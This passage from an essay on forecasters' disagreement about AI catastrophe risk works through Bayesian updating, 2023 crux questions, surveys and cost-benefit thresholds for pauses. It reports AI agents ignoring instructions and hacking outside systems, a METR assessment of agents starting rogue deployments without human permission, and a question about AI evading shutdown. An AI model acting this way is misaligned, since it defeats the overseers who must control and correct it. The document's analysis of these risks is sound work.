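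Joel should give his final estimate in private, then give another some months later. If he returns to 9% with no new information, most of the six-point change was temporary. He may have given in to pressure, or he may have since forgotten a good argument, so the organiser should show him his earlier reasons and ask whether he still accepts them.

An experiment could detect pressure across a whole group. The organiser would randomly assign people to discussions in which their own side is either outnumbered six to two or in the majority by the same margin, and give every group the same written arguments. If skeptics raise their estimates and concerned participants lower theirs when outnumbered, but both hardly move when in the majority, the balance of the group is affecting their estimates. Private answers before and after each discussion would show whether participants had changed their minds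 or only what they were willing to say publicly.

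## What new evidence does to the gap

The debates gave each side the other's arguments but little new information about AI. Since then, AI has improved quickly, companies have disclosed incidents, and evaluators have tested models far more capable than those of 2023. Under Bayes' rule, such evidence often doesn't bring the two sides together.

Evidence that both sides interpret alike multiplies each side's odds by the same factor, so the ratio of their odds stays the same. The table shows this for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, first pointing towards catastrophe and then away from it.

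| | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 |
| Five times as probable if catastrophe is coming | 55.6% | 0.60% | 55.0 | 208 |
| Five times as probable if it isn't | 4.8% | 0.02% | 4.7 | 208 |

In percentage points, bad news looks like polarisation and good news looks like reconciliation. In both cases, the two sides interpreted the evidence identically.

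### What brings estimates together

Enough evidence in one direction can make the remaining difference unimportant. After six independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of catastrophe, the concerned side would put the probability at 99.97% and the skeptics would put it at 94.9%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 208, but few decisions would depend on that difference.

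Evidence can narrow the gap faster if it tests the background models the two sides disagree about. Suppose Rosa and Sam consider two models of the future. In the first, AI outgrows human control within decades, and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. In the second, change is slow enough for institutions to correct mistakes, and the risk is 0.1%. Rosa and Sam agree on these risks, but Rosa gives the first model a probability of 65% and Sam gives it 2%. They then see test results that are 20 times as probable under one model as under the other.

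| | Rosa's credence in the first model | Sam's | Rosa's risk | Sam's risk | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65% | 2% | 19.5% | 0.7% | 35 |
| One result for the first model | 97% | 29% | 29% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Two results for it | 99.9% | 89% | 30% | 27% | 1.2 |
| One result against it | 8% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.13% | 21 |
| Two results against it | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.24% | 0.10% | 2.3 |

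The first result in favour of the first model multiplies Sam's odds of catastrophe by about 14 but Rosa's by only 1.7, because she had already mostly accepted that model. Further results in either direction would bring them to the same estimate, but only because they agree on what each model predicts and how much danger it implies.

### Moving apart on the same news

Suppose a company discloses that one of its AI agents ignored instructions. A concerned researcher thinks companies reveal only a fraction of their problems, so she considers the disclosure 60% probable if the world is heading for catastrophe and 30% probable if it isn't. A skeptic thinks disclosures come from companies that monitor their systems well, so he reverses the two figures. Her estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises from 20% to 33%, and his falls from 0.12% to 0.06%. The ratio of their odds grows from 208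 to about 830, although both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

People can also diverge because they treat all news as support for their side. One test is to ask what they would have concluded from the opposite news. Perhaps the researcher would also have become more worried if no company had disclosed anything, because she would have taken silence as a sign of a cover-up. Her estimate would then rise either way, so the average of her possible later estimates would be higher than her present one, when the two should be equal.

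A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the result the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) presented his view alongside the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Someone who already leans towards the second view could see a model that proves the hypothesis but struggles to plan a wedding as further evidence that AI's abilities are narrow.

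### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

The proof is also relevant to one of the cruxes from the 2023 debate project. The table gives the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded for that question and five others, with the concerned group's figure first.

| Question (by 2030) | Chance of a "yes" | Risk of catastrophe after a "yes" | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Open |
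| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Almost certainly "yes" |
| AI writes better AI-writing software unasked and deploys it without permission | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | No known case |
| Developers try to disable a $10 million system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | Depends on the wording |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | No known case |
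| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | No |

The mathematics question listed the Millennium Prize problems and the unsolved Hilbert problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A panel would still have to confirm that prompts to an AI system produced the key ideas, but Alpöge has said that Claude often outpaced him.

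The skeptics gave this outcome twice the probability that the concerned group did. Neither group expected it to matter much. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was slightly lower after a "yes" (20%) than after a "no" (23.75%). Yudkowsky's alarm therefore differs from what most concerned participants forecast three years earlier.

The fourth question's wording leaves its crux in doubt even after relevant events. In 2026, AI agents acting on their own carried out hacking, which counts as power-seeking under the question's rules, but the rules don't say whether stopping one agent counts as trying to disable the whole system. The last question requires enforced international agreements, so the voluntary global slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026 would not meet it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Huang and President Trump disagreed, according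 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

The evaluator question was the project's best convergent crux. The closest thing to an answer so far is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, formerly ARC Evals. METR examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with it, and assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

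A skeptic can point out that this falls short of a "yes", which requires models that can successfully resist being shut down. One skeptic in the 2023 project also argued that even a "yes" might cover only weak forms of the three abilities and would prompt people to strengthen safeguards. A concerned reader can answer that METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and that the question stays open for another four years.

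Neither side should treat the result as a full inspection, because the companies could redact information and could withdraw at any point without public notice. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

A future "no" could also be hard to interpret. METR has given lower priority to a specific test threshold for rogue replication than to measuring general autonomy, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary. If evaluators never test all three abilities, the question could resolve to "no" without giving the concerned side any reason to worry less.

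### How probable was the recent evidence on each view?

Agents have acted against instructions in some incidents, and the forecasts from 2023 give some idea of how surprising these should be. The median concerned participant gave a 15% chance that a leading model would be shown deceiving human experts over a sustained period by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 5%. If that happened, it would favour the concerned view by 3 to 1.

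The ratio depends heavily on how one describes the incidents. With so many agents in use, both sides should have expected at least one to break a rule, so that fact alone has a ratio of about 1. Skeptics should be more surprised than the concerned that agents hacked outside systems, but the limited damage fits the skeptics' expectation that people would notice and contain problems. Suppose the concerned had put the chance of serious disobedience by now at 90% and the chance that people would contain it at 60%, while the skeptics had put them at 40% and 90%. The probability of both happening is then 54% for the concerned and 36% for the skeptics, a ratio of only 1.5.

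The acceleration of AI research is stronger evidence, at least about speed. In November 2026, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers remained in control.

The measurement is hard, and people with access to similar data disagree. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff produced implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that each line was as good as before, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed. In May, METR (2026) had judged that a survey of model use cited in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample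 size and framing. By November, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured speed-up in progress.

Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A reader who can't see the evidence has some reason to use a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

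How strongly the acceleration favours the concerned view is also a matter of judgement. In 2023, the concerned group considered it five times as likely as the skeptics did that AI would write and deploy better AI without being asked, and about seven times as likely that the computing power needed for a leading result would fall a hundredfold within one month. A doubled rate of progress is much less dramatic than either event, so a ratio of 2 or 3 seems reasonable for it.

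Even some worried specialists underestimated the speed-up. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Zvi thinks RSI may be less than a year away and that, if it comes that soon, everyone will probably die.

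A skeptic can accept the first claim and reject the second. The 2023 skeptics already expected AI to surpass humans in most economic work by 2100. If that happens in 2035 instead of 2085, there are 65 years instead of 15 for something to go wrong before 2100. An earlier arrival is a reason to raise the estimate, but it doesn't answer the skeptics' other objections, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

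Years of wide AI use without catastrophe favour the skeptics, but only slightly, because few concerned people expected a catastrophe so soon. Suppose someone who put the risk at 20% by 2100 placed one percentage point of it before the end of 2026. If nothing happens by then, the estimate should fall to 19 / 99, or 19.2%. If the person had placed half the risk before that date, it should fall to 10 / 90, or 11.1%.

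The absence of smaller disasters is slight further evidence for the skeptics. The concerned group put the chance of a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage by 2030 at 17%, and the skeptics put it at 3%. If the risk was spread evenly over the years to 2030, the chance of reaching the halfway point without such a disaster was 91% on the concerned view and 98.5% on the skeptical view, a likelihood ratio of 1.08 in the skeptics' favour.

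Multiplying these rough ratios gives 1.5 × 2.5 / 1.08, or about 3.5 in favour of the concerned view. A skeptic who gave a 5% chance that the concerned side had judged the risk correctly, and so put the risk at 1.1%, should now raise that chance to 16% and her risk estimate to 3.2%. A concerned person who gave the skeptics the same 5% chance of being right would move only from 19% to 19.7%. The ratio of their odds falls from 21 to 7, because the evidence bears on whose model is right. The true effect may be smaller, since faster progress could have caused both the acceleration and some of the incidents.

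### Have the estimates moved?

The best recent evidence about people changing their minds comes from LEAP. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the organisers repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panelists answered using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

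The averages below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). There were 264 experts and superforecasters in total, and each row compares answers from the same people.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

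The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, while the gap between experts and the public grew. Although the averages moved, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Of the rest, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

Superforecasters in Wave 8 expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. They gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts gave the same chance by 2030. In the XPT, by contrast, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, though the two groups of superforecasters may contain different people.

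The two groups have come closer on how large AI's impact will be, but this doesn't show that they have come closer on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A technology could reach level 10 by curing most diseases or by killing everyone, and 70% of the superforecasters in the same survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years.

Survey questions about catastrophe itself mostly went to different people each time. This is true of the XPT and LEAP, and of the surveys of AI researchers, which drew on two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023. LEAP could solve this by asking its Wave 9 panelists about catastrophe again.

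Individual experts' dated estimates avoid that problem, but few exist. Carlsmith and Hendrycks had both raised theirs by 2023, before the evidence of 2025 and 2026. LeCun was still unworried in October 2026.

Recent changes in people's views have more often been about how fast AI will advance. Zvi wrote that METR's November findings had led many people to shorten their timelines, but that he had changed his only slightly because he had expected something similar. This is reasonable under Bayes' rule, because someone who expected the news should already have accounted for it in their estimate.

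### Writing down the conclusion first

After the event, almost anyone can claim to have expected it. To guard against this, each side can record in advance how probable it considers each result and what it would then conclude. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment of rogue deployments in late 2026. Before seeing the results, Rosa and Sam might write:

| Result | Rosa: chance | Rosa: risk afterwards | Sam: chance | Sam: risk afterwards |
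|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could make rogue deployments highly robust | 45% | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| They could start only small, fragile ones | 45% | 16% | 60% | 0.6% |
| They could not start any | 10% | 10.5% | 30% | 0.3% |

Rosa's later estimates average to her current 19.5% and Sam's to his current 0.7%, so both sets of numbers are coherent. The first result would cut the ratio of their odds from about 35 to 13, although the gap in percentage points would grow. The second would leave the ratio nearly unchanged. If the first result arrives and Sam stays at 0.7%, Rosa can fairly ask why he didn't change his estimate.

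The 2023 project suggests that people predict their own reactions badly. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that concerned participants often said new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet a few changed theirs substantially within weeks because policymakers had begun to pay attention. Quick answers were especially unreliable. When concerned participants thought for about ten minutes about how high the risk would be after two AI-caused disasters of increasing size, their median answer was 37%. When the organisers asked again and recommended spending an hour, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

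Participants should therefore spend time on the few results that matter most and write down their reasons as well as their numbers. A person who later departs from the plan can then say which reason failed. For example, Sam might have promised to move to 2.5% because he assumed robust rogue deployments would require abilities far beyond those of today's models. If METR finds that the deployments needed only a badly secured computing cluster, he could reasonably move less, provided he also explains why such clusters will not remain common.

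## Framing the dispute, and agreeing on action while the numbers differ

The public usually hears this dispute described as a quarrel between camps rather than a question about probabilities, and the camps' names suggest what kind of person belongs to each. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, wrote of AI's "boosters and doomers". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, complained that online debate had begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

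"Doomer" combines a high estimate of the risk, a gloomy temperament and a wish to stop AI, though a person can have any one of these without the others. Labels can also imply how people are supposed to feel. One member of the skeptical group in the 2023 debate project put "risk-concerned" in quotation marks when writing about the other side, because the skeptic was also concerned about the risk but thought it much less probable.

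### Tool or agent

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers.

The answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

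The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

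Answers can be correlated without respondents falling into two groups. Height and shoe size are correlated, for example, but most people are near the middle on both. In the survey, 77% of respondents (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. So at least 20% agreed with both statements, which makes them hard to place in either group.

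Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue the same sub-goals whatever their final goal. For example, a system with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off before finishing it. The abstract reports that only 21% had heard of the idea, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research.

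The survey can't establish this, because worry may lead people to read about AI safety in the first place. A few specialists could also produce the whole pattern. Suppose ten of 100 respondents are safety researchers, who all know the term and are all worried. Of the other 90, ten know the term and 80 don't, and half of each group is worried. Then 75% of those who know the term are worried, compared with 50% of the rest, although knowing it has no effect on anyone. Field could check for this by calculating the correlations among academics alone.

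The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. And people can hold the idea without knowing its name, since 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

In one part of the survey, Field tested cause and effect by randomly assigning each person one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on people's views. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. But the skeptics in the 2023 project had weeks to study the case for concern, and they hardly changed their views either.

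### An evening at Harvard

A live event produced larger changes, mostly among newcomers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards.

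Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down |
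|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The change in the median exaggerates the shift. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same band. The result for experts depends on two people who moved down. Even if experts were as likely to move up as those who knew a great deal, there would be an 8% chance that none of the ten experts would move up.

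Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have given the answers they thought he wanted. The study had no comparison audience and no later survey to show whether the changes lasted. People rated their familiarity only after the event, which may have changed how expert they felt.

Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. Afterwards, people with more familiarity gave lower estimates, the reverse of Field's pattern. Whether people who know the arguments worry more seems to depend a good deal on which group is asked.

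### Persuading and informing

Campaigners, by contrast, want to know what makes people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last with most demographic groups, but fourth with people aged 18 to 24.

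This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the weakest theme has no effect. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. A sentence on a screen is also a poor substitute for an hour's discussion like the one at Harvard.

The test also doesn't measure what anyone learned. A message can persuade people to adopt a view or take an action without informing them, that is, without bringing their beliefs closer to what the evidence supports. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build public pressure for regulation, and they suggest using vivid stories of present harm regardless of how common that harm is. They explain that people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. A campaign could therefore succeed by making people's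 probability estimates less accurate.

An organiser could test whether a message informs people by showing it to a random half of a sample and then questioning both halves. If it does, those who saw it should be better at stating the range of expert estimates, the definition of catastrophe and the best argument on each side. Their confidence is a poor guide to how much they learned. At Harvard, the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%, which could mean that they understood the question better or only that they had heard a good speaker.

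### When a probability is high enough to act on

People don't need to settle on a probability before they can agree on a policy. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk that has probability p and would cause a loss L. Its expected benefit is p × r × L, so it is worth taking when:

p > C / (rL)

The table applies this to three invented measures against a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion.

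| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Benefit at 20% | Benefit at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | $5 billion | 10% | 0.05% | $2 trillion | $12 billion |
| Temporary pause | $1 trillion | 50% | 2% | $10 trillion | $60 billion |
| Permanent ban | $30 trillion | 90% | 33% | $18 trillion | $108 billion |

The concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 should both support the testing. Only the concerned group should support the pause, and neither should support the ban.

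One skeptic in the 2023 project held that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". That is right for measures like the testing, but not for measures like the pause, whose thresholds lie between 1% and 25%.

People can also agree on the probability of catastrophe, p, and disagree about r, how well a policy would work. Someone who puts p at 95% but thinks only a ban could work may oppose testing as a distraction, while someone who puts it at 1% supports testing. People debating a policy therefore need to estimate both the danger and how well the policy would work.

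The probability matters more when the question is how much to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculates this amount for a risk that arrives in about ten years. He values an American life at $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use, and assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
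|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

In Jones's rough version of the formula, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 0.33%, so a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% would spend nothing. That threshold counts only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present population as well triples the value at stake and lowers the threshold to about 0.11%, just below the skeptic's estimate. The comparison is loose, because the skeptics' 0.12% covered the whole period to 2100.

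Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even on LeCun's low estimate. But they assume the payment would eliminate the risk, which no known measure would do. They also use probabilities of 1% for LeCun's view, although in 2024 he put the risk below 0.01%.

### Losses so large that the probability stops mattering

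A critic can object that the analyst can set L to any value. If L includes everyone who might ever live, almost any probability exceeds the threshold. Making the loss a million times larger lowers the threshold for the pause from 2% to 0.000002%, and even Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is ten times that. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes how, under this reasoning, avoidable suffering and shorter lives among people alive today are negligible compared with the loss of the future.

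The problem is older than the AI debate. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined dangers from physics experiments and concluded that the acceptable risk was far less than one in a quadrillion a year. He conceded that this limit might be too strict under some forms of cost-benefit analysis.

With losses that large, the formula can also justify opposite policies. A ban on advanced AI and a rush to build a safe version first could both pass, since a supporter of either can claim that it reduces the risk by at least one in a billion. One safeguard is to check whether a policy still passes when future people are left out, as they are in Jones's main calculation. If it passes only when they are included, the disagreement is partly about ethics, and better forecasts won't settle it.

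Another approach avoids putting a price on the catastrophe. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), when the damage could be catastrophic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks only that regulators choose the least costly way of reaching their aim, rather than do a full cost-benefit analysis. This rule helps people choose between two kinds of testing, but somebody still has to decide how much safety to aim for.

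### Measures that carry risks of their own

A real pause might do harm, a possibility the table leaves out. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early could discredit a later one. Development could move underground or into military programmes with less oversight. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Governments might also build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause.

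The formula can include such harm. If the measure has a probability q of causing a separate loss M, the threshold becomes:

p > (C + qM) / (rL)

Suppose the $1 trillion pause has a 1% chance of causing a different disaster that costs $100 trillion. Its threshold then doubles from 2% to 4%. The decision stays the same for someone who puts the risk at 20% or 0.12%, but it reverses for someone at 3%. If the pause makes the original catastrophe more likely, r is negative and no estimate of the risk can justify the pause. A worried person therefore has as much reason as a skeptic to examine how a pause could fail.

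### What delay costs

C should also include the benefits that people lose by waiting. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people alive today can expect another 40 years of life without it and 1,400 years with it, if it goes well. Launching it at once increases their life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

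This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The model also treats length of life as all that matters, so killing 97% of people at once to give the other 3% their 1,400 years would be justified under it. It compares launching now only with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety work during a delay, the best choice is often to wait, usually for months or a few years.

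In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people, though he said in an online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this stance all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, rejects the argument altogether and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

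The deaths that superintelligence could prevent affect the two sides' views of a delay very differently. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay must lower the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (62 million / 8.3 billion) to save more of the people alive today than it loses. Someone who puts that probability at 20% would support the delay if it removed about 4% of the risk, but someone who puts it at 0.12% could not support it even if it removed all of the risk. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the second person would support a delay that removed more than 62% of the risk.

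Two people with the same estimate of the danger could disagree about whether to build AI because one values extra income more. In slides on AI and growth, Jones (2025) considered AI that greatly speeds up growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. In this scenario, people who still value extra income a good deal as they get richer should accept a risk of up to 33%. For people who value it much less as they get richer, the limit is 2% or less, but it rises to 25% if AI also halves death rates.

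Lack of consensus on catastrophic AI risk is no reason to leave it out of the calculation. When one side estimates 20% and the other 0.12%, both put the risk above zero. Some opponents of regulation argue that the benefits are certain while there is no consensus on the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis making this argument.

### Statements that opponents can sign

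Both sides' risk estimates can justify measures that require little sacrifice, so opponents should be able to support some of the same ones. The best-known joint text, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, contains no probabilities or specific measures. It is a single sentence calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the Harvard event, 93% of the audience agreed with it before the talk, and only 57% put the risk at 40% or more, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower estimate. People with different estimates can agree on the statement partly because it doesn't specify what anyone would have to give up.

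In November 2025, Asterisk published a more detailed agreement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by two groups with very different expectations. One group was Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The other was Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. The agreement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

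The text uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

| Subject | Agreed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Whether it is likely within the next decade |
| Tests | AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much the scores reveal about real work |
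| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against AI far more capable than people |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would lead to an explosion in abilities or run into limits outside the laboratory |

Both groups also want independent audits, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government and published accounts of companies' safety measures. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. None of these policies requires a pause, and the text gives no probability of catastrophe.

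The agreement fits the 2023 finding that different expectations for 2030 explain little of the dispute about 2100. The agreement may not last if events start to resemble one side's forecast more than the other's. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* side, calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic" and forecasts that AI will begin improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years.

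Both sides can also make the same mistake. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast may prove too cautious, because in March 2026 Kestin and Soares already cited novel contributions by AI to theoretical physics.

The authors planned to develop measures that would show early which of their two futures is arriving. Kapoor and Narayanan have since worked on new ways of testing AI outside standard benchmarks (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026), but none of that paper's 18 authors co-wrote *AI 2027*. A test designed by both sides would be harder for either to dismiss.

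Other coalitions bring together people with different worries. Groups that campaign about the risk of extinction from AI, such as ControlAI and Pause AI, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside trade unions and religious organisations. A teachers' union can want people to stay in charge of AI because of AI's effects on children and jobs, whatever the union thinks about extinction.

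In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow development if AI starts to improve faster than people can understand or control it. They did not ask for a pause, as Shivam notes in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

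The signatories disagreed about whether anyone should use such tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the laboratories to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in.

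People who agree to build the means to pause AI development can also write down when they would use it. For the $1 trillion pause in the table, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% would pause now. Someone who puts it at 0.12% would wait until their estimate reached 2%, which would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 17. They could name in advance the test results or incidents they would count as evidence that strong, so that their opponents could hold them to it.
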